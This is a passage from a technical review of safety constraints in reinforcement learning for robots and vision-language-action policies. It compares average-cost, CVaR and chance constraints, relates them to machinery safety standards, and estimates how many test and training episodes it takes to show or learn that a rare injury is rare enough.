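On PointPush1, another of Tetteh and Fleming's navigation tasks, OQ-SAC's mean cost was 20 and the mean of its worst 10% of episodes was 204, so nearly all the cost fell in those episodes. The paper gives the ratio as 10.2, but it can't exceed 10 when costs are non-negative, and the excess comes from rounding. For a policy like this, a CVaR constraint with a budget of 25 is nearly equivalent to an expected-cost constraint with a budget of 2.5.

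The best evidence that a tail constraint can have a different effect from an average-cost constraint comes from a small maze that McCarthy and colleagues also used. The robot can take a short path, which usually costs 2 but costs 20 when a guard is present, or a long path that always costs 4. The budget is 5. If the guard appears in 10% of episodes, the short path costs 3.8 on average and meets an average budget, but its worst 5% of episodes cost 20. Tightening the average budget would not help, because any limit that rules out the short path also rules out the long one.

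SAC-Lagrangian took the short path in every run. The tail constraint favoured the long path, but the policy still had to discover it. WCSAC learned it in only 30% of runs and otherwise tended to get stuck without reaching the goal, while ORAC, which explores more, learned it in 80%. When the guard appeared in 15% of episodes, WCSAC learned the long path in 60% of runs and ORAC in 100%.

The guard appears far more often than a serious injury should. With a 5% tail, the CVaR of the short path is $2 + 360p$, where $p$ is the probability of a guard. If the guard appeared in fewer than one episode in 120, the short path would meet the tail constraint too, and would be preferred for its higher reward.

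### Counting catastrophes

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, report both the mean cost and the catastrophe rate in simulated driving tests. The catastrophe rate is the share of episodes whose cost exceeds 100, four times the budget. A chance constraint limits this rate, but they trained every policy in the main comparison under an average-cost budget of 25.

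One driving experiment used CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a description, to add a bonus to the reward for scenes that looked safe. The catastrophe rate fell from 31.6% to 19.4% in the hardest setting, rose from 14.0% to 32.7% in the easiest, and did not change clearly in the others. Part of the improvement in the hardest setting may come from cars that barely drove, since 28.6% of episodes with the bonus had no cost and very little return, compared with 5.2% without it.

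By Markov's inequality, an average budget of 25 allows up to 25% of episodes to cost 100 or more. Catastrophe rates of 31.6% and 32.7% exceed that limit, so those policies must have broken their average budget too. In a racing task, five policies trained with CLIP had an average cost of 24.94 and a catastrophe rate of 8%. Their combined average was within budget, but three of the five exceeded it individually, so the 8% rate doesn't describe policies that met the constraint. One of the two policies within budget had a mean cost of 9.9 over 20 episodes, including one catastrophe that must have accounted for more than half the total cost. None of the five policies completed even one stage of the track.

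A catastrophe rate is easier to interpret than CVaR because it gives the proportion of runs that went badly wrong. But it doesn't measure how badly they went, and it depends on the threshold used to define a catastrophe. If every violation adds 1 to a run's cost, a run in which a car drives off the road for 101 steps counts as a catastrophe, while one in which it hits a pedestrian once doesn't.

Keswani and colleagues also tried a much stricter limit, an average of 0.1 violations per episode, in the same driving simulator. Every method they tested exceeded it, though the tail-aware methods came closest to meeting it. They attribute the remaining violations to unavoidable randomness in the traffic.

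### No comparison on a VLA policy

All these policies are small networks that don't take instructions. A limited search found no experiment that trains the same VLA policy under an expected-cost constraint and under a chance, CVaR or worst-case constraint, with everything else unchanged. SafeVLA limits average cost, and so does *SafeDojo* (2026), which trains a VLA policy in a learned simulation. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives SafeVLA as its example of constrained training for VLA policies.

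Tayal and Nambi come closest to testing this with ShieldVLA, which they compare with SafeVLA's method in the same environments. But ShieldVLA changes the critic, the safety signal and how training combines that signal with reward, and its safety weight still follows an average-cost budget. Its results therefore can't show what changing only the constraint would achieve.

No SafeVLA episode in Zhang and colleagues' plot had a cost above 10, so the worst 10% averaged at most about four times the budget of 2.3. This rough estimate is slightly better than the result for the best of the five standard methods in Tetteh and Fleming's navigation tests, but the tasks and costs are too different for a direct comparison.

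In *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026), the VLA policy π0.5 completed 88.0% of episodes in a set of simulated manipulation tasks, but only 70.5% of episodes were free of violations such as pushing the wrong object or pressing too hard. When the policy proposed several actions in the same situation, learned critics ranked their safety little better than chance. When an exact copy of the simulator was used to predict each action's outcome, the share of safe episodes rose by 11.5 to 25.7 percentage points. A CVaR or reachability method that relies on a learned critic to steer a VLA policy would face the same difficulty, whichever measure of cost it constrains.

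## How many episodes does it take to show that a harm is rare enough?

A test of 100 or 200 episodes can show that a robot bumps into things less often than before, but it reveals very little about an injury that happens once in a million episodes. Engineers have to decide how rare the injury must be before they can work out how many episodes are enough. Standards for industrial machinery contain the most concrete figures for this limit.

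### How machinery standards grade a hazard

ISO 13849 covers the safety functions of a machine's control system, such as a light curtain that stops a press when a hand crosses it. A guide to its 2015 edition by IFA (2017), the research institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers, explains how a designer grades each hazard with three questions:

- severity: is the likely injury slight and normally reversible, or is it irreversible or fatal?
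- exposure: do people enter the danger zone rarely and briefly, or often or for long periods? (More than once every 15 minutes counts as often.)
- avoidability: can a person get out of the way under certain conditions, or hardly at all?

The answers determine the required performance level, from level a for the mildest combination to level e for the worst. A paper-cutting guillotine can amputate a hand, its operator reaches under the blade all day, and the blade falls too fast to dodge, so its main safety functions need level e. The two severity grades differ mainly in whether the injury heals.

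Each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has a similar scale of safety integrity levels (SIL). The SIL ranges below come from Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, and apply to functions that must act at least once a year.

| Dangerous failures per hour | ISO 13849 | IEC 61508 |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ | a | – |
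| $3 \times 10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ | b | SIL 1 |
| $10^{-6}$ to $3 \times 10^{-6}$ | c | SIL 1 |
| $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ | d | SIL 2 |
| $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | e | SIL 3 |
| $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ | – | SIL 4 |

ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, applies these scales. *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025) describes the final draft of the 2025 edition. Most robots' safety functions need level d or SIL 2. The old edition also required a redundant design, but manufacturers can now do without one if dangerous failures stay below $4.43 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour. Robots too light, slow and weak to do much damage (at most 10 kg, 250 mm/s and 50 N) need only level b or SIL 1.

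For complete robot installations, IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* lists default levels for each function, such as c for an emergency stop and d for a protective stop. A designer can depart from these defaults after a more thorough risk assessment. However, the part of the standard on robots themselves excludes consumer products, medical robots and service robots in places open to the public (ISO, 2025), so it sets no target rate for a household robot running a VLA policy.

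### From an hourly failure rate to an episode

A dangerous failure stops a safety function from working when it is needed. It leads to an injury only if somebody is in the way and can't escape. A robot can also injure someone while all its safety functions are working, for example by handing them a cup of scalding tea.

Converting the hourly rate into a figure per episode therefore takes several assumptions. Suppose a protective stop fails dangerously $4.43 \times 10^{-7}$ times per hour and an episode lasts one minute. The failure rate per episode is

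$$\frac{4.43 \times 10^{-7}}{60} \approx 7.4 \times 10^{-9}$$

or one in 135 million. Suppose also that the policy needs the stop so often that every failure soon leads to one uncontrolled approach, after which staff repair the robot. If one such approach in ten injures somebody, failures of the stop cause about one injury in 1.35 billion episodes. The figure leaves out every injury that the stop was never designed to prevent.

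A limit of one injury in a million one-minute episodes allows $6 \times 10^{-5}$ injuries per hour, or about one every two years if the robot runs continuously. Of the five performance levels, only level a, the weakest, allows a single safety function to fail that often.

Engineers calculate hardware failure rates from the failure records of components, the amount of redundancy and the coverage of automatic self-tests, rather than by running a machine for millions of hours. IFA distinguishes these random hardware failures from systematic ones, such as specification and software errors, which only a change to the design or process can remove. Lundteigen warns that the calculated rates do not account for every type of failure. A neural network's bad decisions resemble software errors more than worn-out parts, and no component catalogue lists how often they occur, so engineers mostly have to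 run episodes of the policy and count the failures.

### Counting clean episodes

Suppose each episode independently has the same unknown probability $p$ of causing an injury. The probability of $N$ episodes without any injury is $(1-p)^N$. To find the 95% upper limit on $p$, set this equal to 0.05:

$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 200 clean episodes, the limit is 1.5%. SafeVLA's navigation test had 200 episodes in total. Policy B, which injures a person in one episode in 500, would have a 67% chance of completing that many without injuring anyone. Showing that $p$ is at most one in a million takes three million clean episodes.

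A policy whose true injury rate is exactly at the limit of one in a million episodes has only a 5% chance of completing three million episodes without an injury. A policy with a tenth of that rate still fails the test about a quarter of the time, because it causes at least one injury. If the test plan permits one injury, the required number of episodes rises to about 4.7 million.

Estimating $p$ takes far more episodes than putting a ceiling on it. The observed fraction of harmful episodes has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$, so its relative error is

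$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{Np}}$$

For a relative error of 10%, $N$ has to be about $100/p$, so about 100 injuries would occur during the test. Nobody could justify that on physical robots, but in simulation it only takes computing time, which importance sampling can reduce.

| Injury probability per episode | Clean episodes for a 95% limit | Time on one robot, at a minute each | Episodes to estimate it within 10% |
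|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 1,500 | 25 hours | 50,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3 weeks | 1 million |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 5.7 years | 100 million |
| 1 in 135 million | 406 million | 770 years | 14 billion |

### Averages, tails and worst cases

The other constraints need the same kind of test, with a different limit on $p$. Suppose an injury costs 1,000, nothing else has a cost, and the budget is 2.3.

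| Constraint | Permitted injury probability | Clean episodes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance, $\delta = 1\%$ | 1% | 300 |
| Expected cost | 0.23% | 1,300 |
| CVaR, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 0.023% | 13,000 |
| CVaR, $\alpha = 0.01$ | 0.0023% | 130,000 |
| Chance, $\delta = 10^{-6}$ | 0.0001% | 3 million |
| Almost-sure | 0 | No number is enough |

The rows for expected cost and CVaR assume a known maximum cost of 1,000 per episode. Without a maximum, no number of clean episodes can bound either quantity, because an accident that hasn't yet been seen could be costly enough to push both over any budget.

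Estimating CVaR from a sample is harder when the tail is small, since the estimate rests on only $\alpha N$ episodes. Applying Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, with $\nu$ as the value at risk, the standard error in a large sample is roughly

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{SD}\big[(C-\nu)^+\big]}{\sqrt{N}}$$

For policy B, the true $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}$ is 20, but an estimate from 100 episodes has a standard error of about 45. The estimate is never 20. It is 0 about 82% of the time, when nobody gets hurt, and 100 about 16% of the time, when there is one injury.

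Small tests also tend to underestimate tail costs. In Tetteh and Fleming's example, 10% of episodes cost 100 and the rest cost nothing, so the true $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}$ is 100. About 45% of the time, a test of 100 episodes includes fewer than ten costly ones, and the estimate falls below 100 because the ten highest costs include zeros. With ten or more costly episodes, the estimate is exactly 100, so the average estimate is about 88.

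Sampling alone cannot bound the worst-case cost. After $N$ tests, the chance that the next episode under the same conditions will have a higher cost than all of them is at most $1/(N+1)$. This limits how likely a new maximum is, but not how large it could be. Bounding its size requires an assumption from outside the data, such as a mechanical limit on force or a limit on how fast people move.

### What the roads show

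Makers of self-driving cars faced this problem before makers of general-purpose robots did. Kalra and Paddock published a well-known calculation in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research institute RAND. The death rate on American roads was about 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its own rate was no higher, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the fleet's rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, during which about 96 people would die.

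In 2025, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, a driverless taxi company, reported that its cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than a human benchmark, over 56.7 million miles without a person at the wheel. They could detect this difference because it was large and serious injuries are much more common than deaths. Even if nobody had died in those miles, the 95% upper limit on the death rate would have been about 5.3 per 100 million miles, nearly five times the human rate in the RAND report.

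Waymo's evidence also came from carrying passengers on public roads, which exposed people to whatever risk remained. A robot maker that relies on deployment for the missing episodes exposes its customers in the same way.

### Few real trials and many simulated ones

Robot researchers usually have far less data. According to *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), practical constraints often limit tests of robot manipulation to between 10 and 60 trials, and researchers often don't report whether their comparisons are statistically valid. Sixty trials without harm give an upper bound of about 5% on the probability of harm, and ten give a bound of 26%.

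Simulation can help fill the gap. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, combine the two kinds of evidence in a method called SureSim. They run $n$ real trials, reproduce each one in simulation with the same object in the same position, and run $N$ further simulations. If $Y_i$ is the score of a real trial and $f_i$ the score of a simulated one, the estimate of average real performance is

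$$\frac{1}{n+N}\sum_{i=1}^{n+N} f_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i)$$

The first term is the average simulated score, and the second corrects it by the average difference between real and simulated scores. A confidence interval around this estimate is valid even if the simulator is systematically wrong.

In one experiment, a robot trained to pick up a toy tomato was tested on other objects. With 60 real objects and up to 700 additional simulated ones, SureSim gave a 90% interval for the robot's average score that was 0.16 wide, compared with 0.187 from the real trials alone. SureSim needed over 25% fewer real trials than would be needed for an interval that narrow without simulation. For π0, a VLA policy, the reduction was just over 20% when real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.59. With easier starting positions, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and simulation did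 not reduce the number of real trials needed.

SureSim bounds an average, and more simulation can't make up for a shortage of real trials. For a rare injury the limitation is severe:

$$P(\text{real injury}) \le P(\text{simulated injury}) + P(\text{real injury that the simulation misses})$$

A billion simulated episodes may show that the first term on the right is tiny. But after 60 paired trials without an injury, the second term could still be as high as 5%, so the guaranteed limit remains 5%. An engineer can claim a lower limit only by assuming that the simulator reproduces this type of accident.

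That assumption is doubtful for world models, which are networks that predict what a robot's cameras would see after each action. *WorldFailBench* (2026) tested seven of them against conventional simulators and a physical humanoid, and found that a world model can match how often a policy really succeeds but still misrepresent how it fails. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) reduced world models' optimism by 12.4 percentage points by adding new policy failures to the training data. But this lowered the predicted value of successful actions as well as failing ones, so it didn't necessarily make the models better at recognising danger.

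*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (2026) and the related *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026) use betting to draw conclusions from a few real trials. A hypothetical gambler bets against a claim about the robot, at odds that would be fair if the claim were true. If it is true, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the starting stake by 20, so a tester can reject the claim with 95% confidence once that happens. Testers can check after every trial and stop whenever they like, whereas repeatedly extending an ordinary test until it passes raises the chance of a false pass.

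Both papers use simulators to reduce the number of real trials, and both bound average performance. Chen and Weng note that simple averaging of real trials is inefficient when outcomes have a long tail. But betting alone doesn't reduce the three million episodes needed. Suppose a gambler bets against the claim that injuries happen in at least one episode in a million. The boldest strategy is to stake everything on "no injury" each time. Each episode without an injury multiplies the stake by only $1/(1-10^{-6})$, so it takes about three million episodes to reach 20 times the original stake, and a single injury loses everything.

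### Setting a threshold by risk control

Risk control uses test episodes to choose a setting for a system, such as how cautious it should be, and guarantees that the risk is below a target. Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, apply it to a VLA policy that can ask a human expert for help. A small added network predicts how far the policy's next action will be from an expert's. If the predicted distance exceeds a threshold, the expert supplies the action instead.

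To choose the threshold, Liu and colleagues run the same calibration tasks with each of $K$ candidates. For each candidate, they calculate how likely it would be to see so few failures if the true failure rate were exactly the target $\epsilon$. They accept the candidate if that probability is at most $\delta/K$. They divide by $K$ because, with many candidates, one might pass by luck. They then pick the accepted threshold under which the expert was needed least often.

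The method raised average task success by 9.2 to 11.2 percentage points on simulated manipulation tasks and met the target success rate in most settings. It bounds the probability that a task fails, which is an average of zeros and ones. If an engineer counted injuries instead of failed tasks, the bound would be a chance constraint. But with 20 candidates and $\delta = 5\%$, showing that the injury probability is below one in a million would take about six million episodes without an injury per candidate, or 120 million in all.

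Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2022, needs fewer. If $k$ of $n$ calibration episodes contain the harm, it accepts a setting when

$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le \epsilon$$

With no injuries and $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$, 999,999 episodes are enough. The number is lower because the guarantee is weaker. It limits the risk averaged over all the calibration sets a laboratory might have drawn, so a laboratory that draws an unlucky set may deploy a setting that exceeds the target. A policy with three times the permitted risk would still have a 5% chance of causing no injuries in a million episodes. The method also assumes that a more cautious setting never makes an episode worse, which can be false because changing when a robot asks for help changes everything that happens afterwards.

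None of these methods bounds a tail directly, but an engineer could apply them to CVaR by fixing $\nu$ and scoring each episode as $\nu + (C-\nu)^+/\alpha$, because the average of that score is never below CVaR. For an injury with a fixed cost and $\nu = 0$, this multiplies the required number of clean episodes by $1/\alpha$, as in the table above.

### When the deployment scenes are different

Badithela and colleagues, like Liu and colleagues, assume that the test scenes are a random sample of the scenes the robot will face in use. Badithela and colleagues approximated the real range of objects with about 120, mostly toy kitchen items. VIA, the CVaR-trained navigation policy, collided almost five times as often in physical trials as in simulation, so a limit based on the simulated trials would have been badly wrong.

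Sometimes an engineer can establish that no scene is more than $r$ times as common in use as in testing. The probability of harm in use is then at most $r$ times the probability in testing. With $r = 10$, verifying a limit of one in a million takes 30 million test episodes without harm instead of three million. A verified limit on $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}$ already allows for a tenfold shift, because the average cost stays within the limit even if some episodes become up to ten times as likely.

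Neither calculation covers scenes that were missing from the tests. If 1% of the robot's work will be in such scenes, and the policy might cause harm in every one of them, no amount of testing elsewhere can bring the guaranteed limit below 1%. Retraining the policy causes a similar problem, because the episodes without harm were run with the old network.

Repeating tests in the same places doesn't help much either. Suppose a laboratory runs three million episodes without harm, 30,000 in each of 100 homes chosen at random. For a danger that depends on the home, such as a steep staircase, the sample size is only 100, and up to 3% of homes could still be dangerous. Three million episodes would be enough for a limit of one in a million if the episodes were independent.

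## What does training against a rare harm cost for a large policy?

Engineers need many harmless episodes to verify that an injury is rare, but training a policy to avoid that injury requires episodes in which somebody gets hurt, because the algorithm learns almost nothing about injuries from harmless ones. A large policy also runs far fewer training episodes than a small one because it has to process camera images at every step.

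### How many injuries SafeVLA's training would contain

Zhang and colleagues used eight H100 GPUs to train the SafeVLA policy for 15 million steps each on navigation and picking up objects, and 25 million on fetching. They ran 32 copies of the simulator in parallel and updated the policy after every 128 steps in each copy, or 4,096 steps in total. The navigation run therefore had about 3,700 updates.

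They don't report the average episode length, but an episode lasts at most 600 steps, so 15 million steps make up at least 25,000 episodes. Successful episodes end sooner. If the average was 150 steps, the run had 100,000 episodes. The table shows how often an injury would appear if its probability stayed constant throughout the run.

| Injury probability per episode | Expected injuries in 25,000 episodes | Chance of no injury in 25,000 episodes | Average updates per injury, at 600 steps an episode | Expected injuries in 100,000 episodes |
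|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 25 | almost zero | 146 | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.5 | 8% | 1,465 | 10 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.25 | 78% | 14,650 | 1 |

An injury with a probability of one in 100,000 would most likely never occur in the shorter run. Fetching had two thirds more steps, which makes little difference. If the training works, the probability also falls during training, so later updates contain even fewer injuries.

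A policy exactly at a limit of one in a million causes one injury per million episodes on average. At 600 steps per episode, a million episodes equal 40 navigation runs. Estimating the injury probability to within 10% takes about 100 injuries, or 4,000 runs, and the estimate applies only to the policy that produced those episodes.

The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ would also rise too slowly. In SafeVLA's published update rule, $\lambda$ changes by 0.035 times the gap between the average cost and the budget. Suppose each injury had a cost of 1, with a separate budget of one injury per million episodes. Each update has enough steps for about seven full-length episodes, so one injury would raise $\lambda$ by about 0.005. A policy that injured someone in one episode in 1,000 would have a thousand times the budgeted injury rate, yet its 25 injuries would leave $\lambda$ at only about 0.13 by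 the end of training. A larger step size would make $\lambda$ rise faster, but then a single injury would make it jump.

Other VLA projects work with even less experience. *SafeDojo*, which trains a VLA policy in a learned simulation, used between 20 and 100 policy updates and 1,500 recorded episodes for each group of four tasks. It used 50 demonstrations per task to adapt to a physical robot. *CoFreeVLA* (Liu, Ou and Zhang, 2026) used 350 real episodes to adapt a collision predictor for two-armed robots. A harm with a probability of one in 1,000 per episode has a 70% chance of never occurring in 350 episodes. The humanoid that learned to squat in Mestres and colleagues' experiments had the equivalent of 1.2 million episodes, but its policy was a small network that didn't process images.

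### How the required data grows with the constraint

Whichever constraint engineers choose, the algorithm has to learn from the same few injuries. Theoretical results show how quickly the amount of data it needs can grow as each constraint becomes stricter.

For CVaR, Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023) give such a result in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*. They study regret, the total shortfall between a learning algorithm and the best policy over $K$ episodes. In a problem with $S$ states and $A$ actions, no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than $\sqrt{SAK/\alpha}$, apart from constants. Dividing by $K$ gives the average shortfall per episode, so bringing it down to $\epsilon$ takes roughly

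$$K \approx \frac{SA}{\alpha\,\epsilon^2}$$

episodes. Going from the worst 10% of episodes to the worst 0.1% multiplies this by 100. Their algorithm matches that rate only if returns vary continuously, which policy B's costs do not. Without that assumption, their guarantee has $\alpha^2$ in place of $\alpha$, and the same change multiplies the number of episodes by 10,000. They maximise CVaR rather than constrain it, but a constraint has to estimate the same tail.

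For average-cost budgets, the important quantity is the slack $\zeta$, which is how far below the budget the safest possible policy can get. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, consider a learner that can query a simulator from any state. If the final policy may exceed the budget by a small amount $\epsilon$, the learner needs on the order of

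$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\epsilon^2}$$

queries, about as many as without a constraint. If the policy has to meet the budget strictly, the number becomes

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^5\,\epsilon^2\,\zeta^2}$$

A probability can't be negative, so a budget of one injury in a million episodes has a slack $\zeta$ of at most $10^{-6}$, and $1/\zeta^2$ is at least $10^{12}$. Allowing a small violation $\epsilon$ doesn't help, because $\epsilon$ must also be well below one in a million to be acceptable, so $1/\epsilon^2$ is also at least $10^{12}$.

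Neither formula predicts how much training a VLA policy needs. Both assume that the learner can treat each state separately, but a robot with a camera almost never sees exactly the same image twice. They also cover the hardest problems of a given size, and a problem whose only cost is a rare injury may be easier.

### A sufficient number of rollouts

Mestres and colleagues, who check each policy update against an estimate of the constraint, give a bound that doesn't depend on the number of states. The estimates are accurate enough for their safety guarantee if the number of rollouts per update is at least the larger of

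$$\frac{2B^2\ln(4/\bar\delta)}{\epsilon^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{2m\tilde B^2\ln(4m/\bar\delta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

The first expression applies to the constraint's value and the second to its gradient. $\epsilon$ is the sampling error the designer tolerates, $\bar\delta$ is the permitted chance that the error in an update's estimates exceeds $\epsilon$, and $m$ is the number of policy parameters. $B$ is the largest value one episode can contribute to the estimate of the constraint, and $\tilde B$ is the largest value it can contribute to any one component of the gradient.

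With $B = 1$, $\epsilon = 10^{-3}$ and $\bar\delta = 0.01$, the first expression gives about 12 million rollouts for one update. The second gives about $4 \times 10^{17}$ for a policy with seven billion parameters and $\tilde B = 1$.

The permitted chance of error also adds up over the updates. Squatting took about 6,000 updates, so at $\bar\delta = 0.01$ the guarantee would become meaningless long before training ended. Keeping the total chance of error at 5% requires a much smaller $\bar\delta$, which raises the first expression to 26 million rollouts per update, or about 160 billion in total. The actual training used 1.2 million.

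The bound gives a number of rollouts that is always enough, and there are two reasons why far fewer may do.

First, it relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range of possible values and so allows for the most variable data within that range. A rare injury varies much less, since nearly every episode gives the same result. Bernstein's inequality also uses the variance. If the true probability of injury is one in 1,000, it reduces the 12 million rollouts to about 16,000. If the probability and the tolerance are both one in a million, it reduces 12 trillion rollouts to 16 million.

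Second, setting $\tilde B = 1$ assumes that one episode could make the largest possible contribution to every component of the gradient at once. If the total size of an episode's contribution does not grow with the network, $\tilde B^2$ falls as $1/m$. The factor $m$ then cancels, and network size matters only through the logarithm.

Even the lower figure of 16 million episodes per update is hundreds of times the 25,000 episodes in SafeVLA's navigation run. To train against a harm this rare, engineers have to make it appear more often in the training episodes or have the policy learn from something other than the harm itself.

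### Scenes built to provoke harm

The simplest approach is to fill the training scenes with hazards. Zhang and colleagues drew on 150,000 computer-generated houses and a library of 800,000 3D objects, and made sure the scenes included hazards such as narrow corners and crowded shelves. Training in one-room scenes without these hazards raised the average number of violations per navigation test from 1.854 to 5.01.

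The policy trained in one-room scenes did slightly worse than FLaRe-RS, which subtracts a fixed penalty for violations from the reward. FLaRe-RS was trained in the full scenes and averaged 4.755 violations. Under these conditions, what the robot encountered in training mattered at least as much as how the algorithm enforced the budget. The comparison is imperfect because a one-room scene also gives the robot less practice at finding its way through a house.

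SafeVLA also had fewer violations than FLaRe in scenes unlike the training houses. Across the 81 kinds of scene in DivScene, SafeVLA averaged 1.0 violations per episode and FLaRe averaged 10.5. In a group of scenes that includes hospitals and kitchens, the averages were 0.4 and 3.5.

However, provoking harm in training changes how often it occurs, and the budget then applies to the altered mix of scenes. Suppose one home in 1,000 has a steep staircase, but half of the training scenes do, and the robot falls down the stairs in 1% of the episodes that include them. It falls in 0.5% of training episodes but only 0.001% of episodes in real homes. This policy would fail a budget of 0.1%, even though its real rate is a hundredth of that.

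Designers may also leave a hazard out of the scenes altogether. Zhang and colleagues found that their five categories had already flagged between 95% and 100% of the violations in the further kinds of unsafe behaviour that GPT-4 identified. This suggests that the categories cover most unsafe behaviour in the simulator, but the recordings came from that same simulator, so they can't show a hazard it doesn't contain.

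### Importance sampling and adversarial search

Importance sampling corrects for the altered frequencies. It multiplies each episode's contribution by a weight equal to the episode's probability in real use divided by its probability in training.

Policy B injures someone in one episode in 500. Suppose a child is in the room in 1% of episodes, and the robot injures the child in 20% of those and injures no one in the rest. If engineers put a child in half of the training episodes, an injury occurs in 10% of them. Each episode with a child has a weight of $0.01/0.5 = 0.02$, so the estimated injury rate is $0.1 \times 0.02 = 0.002$, which matches the true rate. Estimating the rate to a given precision then takes about 1/55 as many episodes.

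The method requires engineers to know how common children are in real homes. If they assume 1% and the true figure is 5%, the estimate is a fifth of what it should be. They also have to know which situations are dangerous. If they make the wrong situation more common in training, the dangerous one becomes rarer, and the estimate is worse than with ordinary sampling.

Weights work best when engineers alter only the starting scene. If they also alter chance events during the episode, such as gusts of wind or sensor errors, the episode's weight is the product of the weights at every step. A weight of 1.05 at each of 600 steps multiplies to about five trillion, so one unusual episode can outweigh all the others.

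Adversarial search uses an algorithm to find dangerous situations. A good policy fails too rarely to guide the search, so *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato et al., 2018) used weaker versions of the policy, such as those saved earlier in training, which fail more often. The researchers trained a network to predict which situations caused failures, then tested the final policy mostly in those situations, weighting the results to keep the estimated failure rate unbiased. In simulated driving and humanoid control, this found failures orders of magnitude faster than random testing.

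The approach assumes that the final policy fails in roughly the same situations as earlier, weaker versions. But training may remove the common failures and leave a rare one that those versions never showed. In that case, finding no failures is only weak evidence that none exist.

Recent work on VLA policies uses more limited searches. Liu, Ou and Zhang deliberately generate arm movements that end close to a collision. Tayal and Nambi look for pairs of camera frames in which their safety scores rank a safe frame as more dangerous than an unsafe one, then ask a large vision-language model for a new scoring criterion that would separate the two. This can correct a flaw in the scores, but only after the robot has recorded an unsafe episode.

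An adversary can also find situations that are possible in the simulator but would rarely occur in a home. If engineers train on these situations without weighting them by likelihood, they in effect replace the average with a worst-case constraint, and the policy may become more cautious than necessary.

### Replaying costly steps

SafeVLA uses PPO, making four passes over each batch of experience before discarding it. If a batch contains one of the two or three injuries in the whole run, the policy learns from that injury in only one update. Methods that store experience can train on the injury again later. Tayal and Nambi's safety critic learns from stored experience so that it can train on unsafe steps even when the latest batch contains few of them.

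*Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (ICML 2025) replays the most extreme samples more often than the rest. This strengthens the learning signal from rare events but also makes them appear more common than they are. If training replays injuries 100 times as often as other steps, a critic that estimates average cost will overestimate it by about a factor of 100 unless each replayed injury has a weight of 1/100.

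Replay doesn't add new accidents to the training data. A network trained on the same fall 1,000 times may learn to avoid that staircase, with its carpet and lighting, while the robot still falls down another one. The stored episode also shows what an older policy did, and the current policy may reach the stairs in a different way.

### Near misses and distances

A robot that hits a person in one episode in 100,000 may come within 5 cm of somebody in one episode in 100. In 25,000 episodes, it would then have about 250 near misses to learn from and most likely no collisions. Distance to the nearest person is even more informative, because it can be measured at every step.

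Liu, Ou and Zhang use both to stop a two-armed robot from hitting itself. Their predictor takes camera images, the arms' positions and the next 16 actions that a VLA policy proposes. It estimates the probability of a collision, the smallest distance between the arms or between an arm and a held object, and the time until contact. Geometry software calculates the correct values from 3D models of the robot, so training requires no physical collisions. The training set has 200,000 simulated examples, with extra copies of those where the arms come close. Training took about three hours on one consumer GPU, plus 45 minutes for the 350 real episodes.

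While the robot runs, the system blocks any plan whose predicted risk is above 0.85, moves the arms apart and lets the policy resume once the risk is below 0.30. Liu, Ou and Zhang tested it with six policies on five tasks, with 30 real trials for each combination. The share of trials with a collision fell from 54% to 23%, and task success rose from 45% to 61%.

Their ablations with one of these policies, RDT-1B, show where the improvement came from:

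| Version | Trials with a collision | Successful trials |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 62% | 40% |
| Blocking risky actions | 42% | 46% |
| Blocking and recovery | 34% | 50% |
| Also training the policy to avoid risk | 29% | 53% |
| Full system, including distance and time predictions | 25% | 56% |

Blocking accounts for more than half of the reduction in collisions. The distance and time predictions account for at most the last four percentage points, or about six collisions in 150 trials, a difference that could be due to chance. They probably helped the robot recover, since the share of blocked episodes that ended in success rose from 70% to 82%. No ablation removes the extra near misses from the training set, so we can't tell from this experiment how much they contributed.

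Near-miss labels treat closeness as a sign of danger, even when the task requires it. In one trial, the robot had to uncap a pen, which brings the arms very close together. The system blocked the correct movement and the trial failed. A robot that helps someone put on a coat has to touch them, while one that swings a knife 20 cm from their face is dangerous but would not be labeled a near miss. An engineer who limits near misses instead of injuries has to know how the two relate, and that relation can change as the policy learns to work closer to people.

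### Imagined episodes

*SafeDojo* replaces the simulator with a world model during policy training. It starts from Wan 2.2, a general video generator, and trains it further on the 1,500 recorded episodes per task group, half of which contain a collision. The VLA policy then trains inside the predicted video. One network detects whether the task is succeeding, and another estimates the probability of contact at each step.

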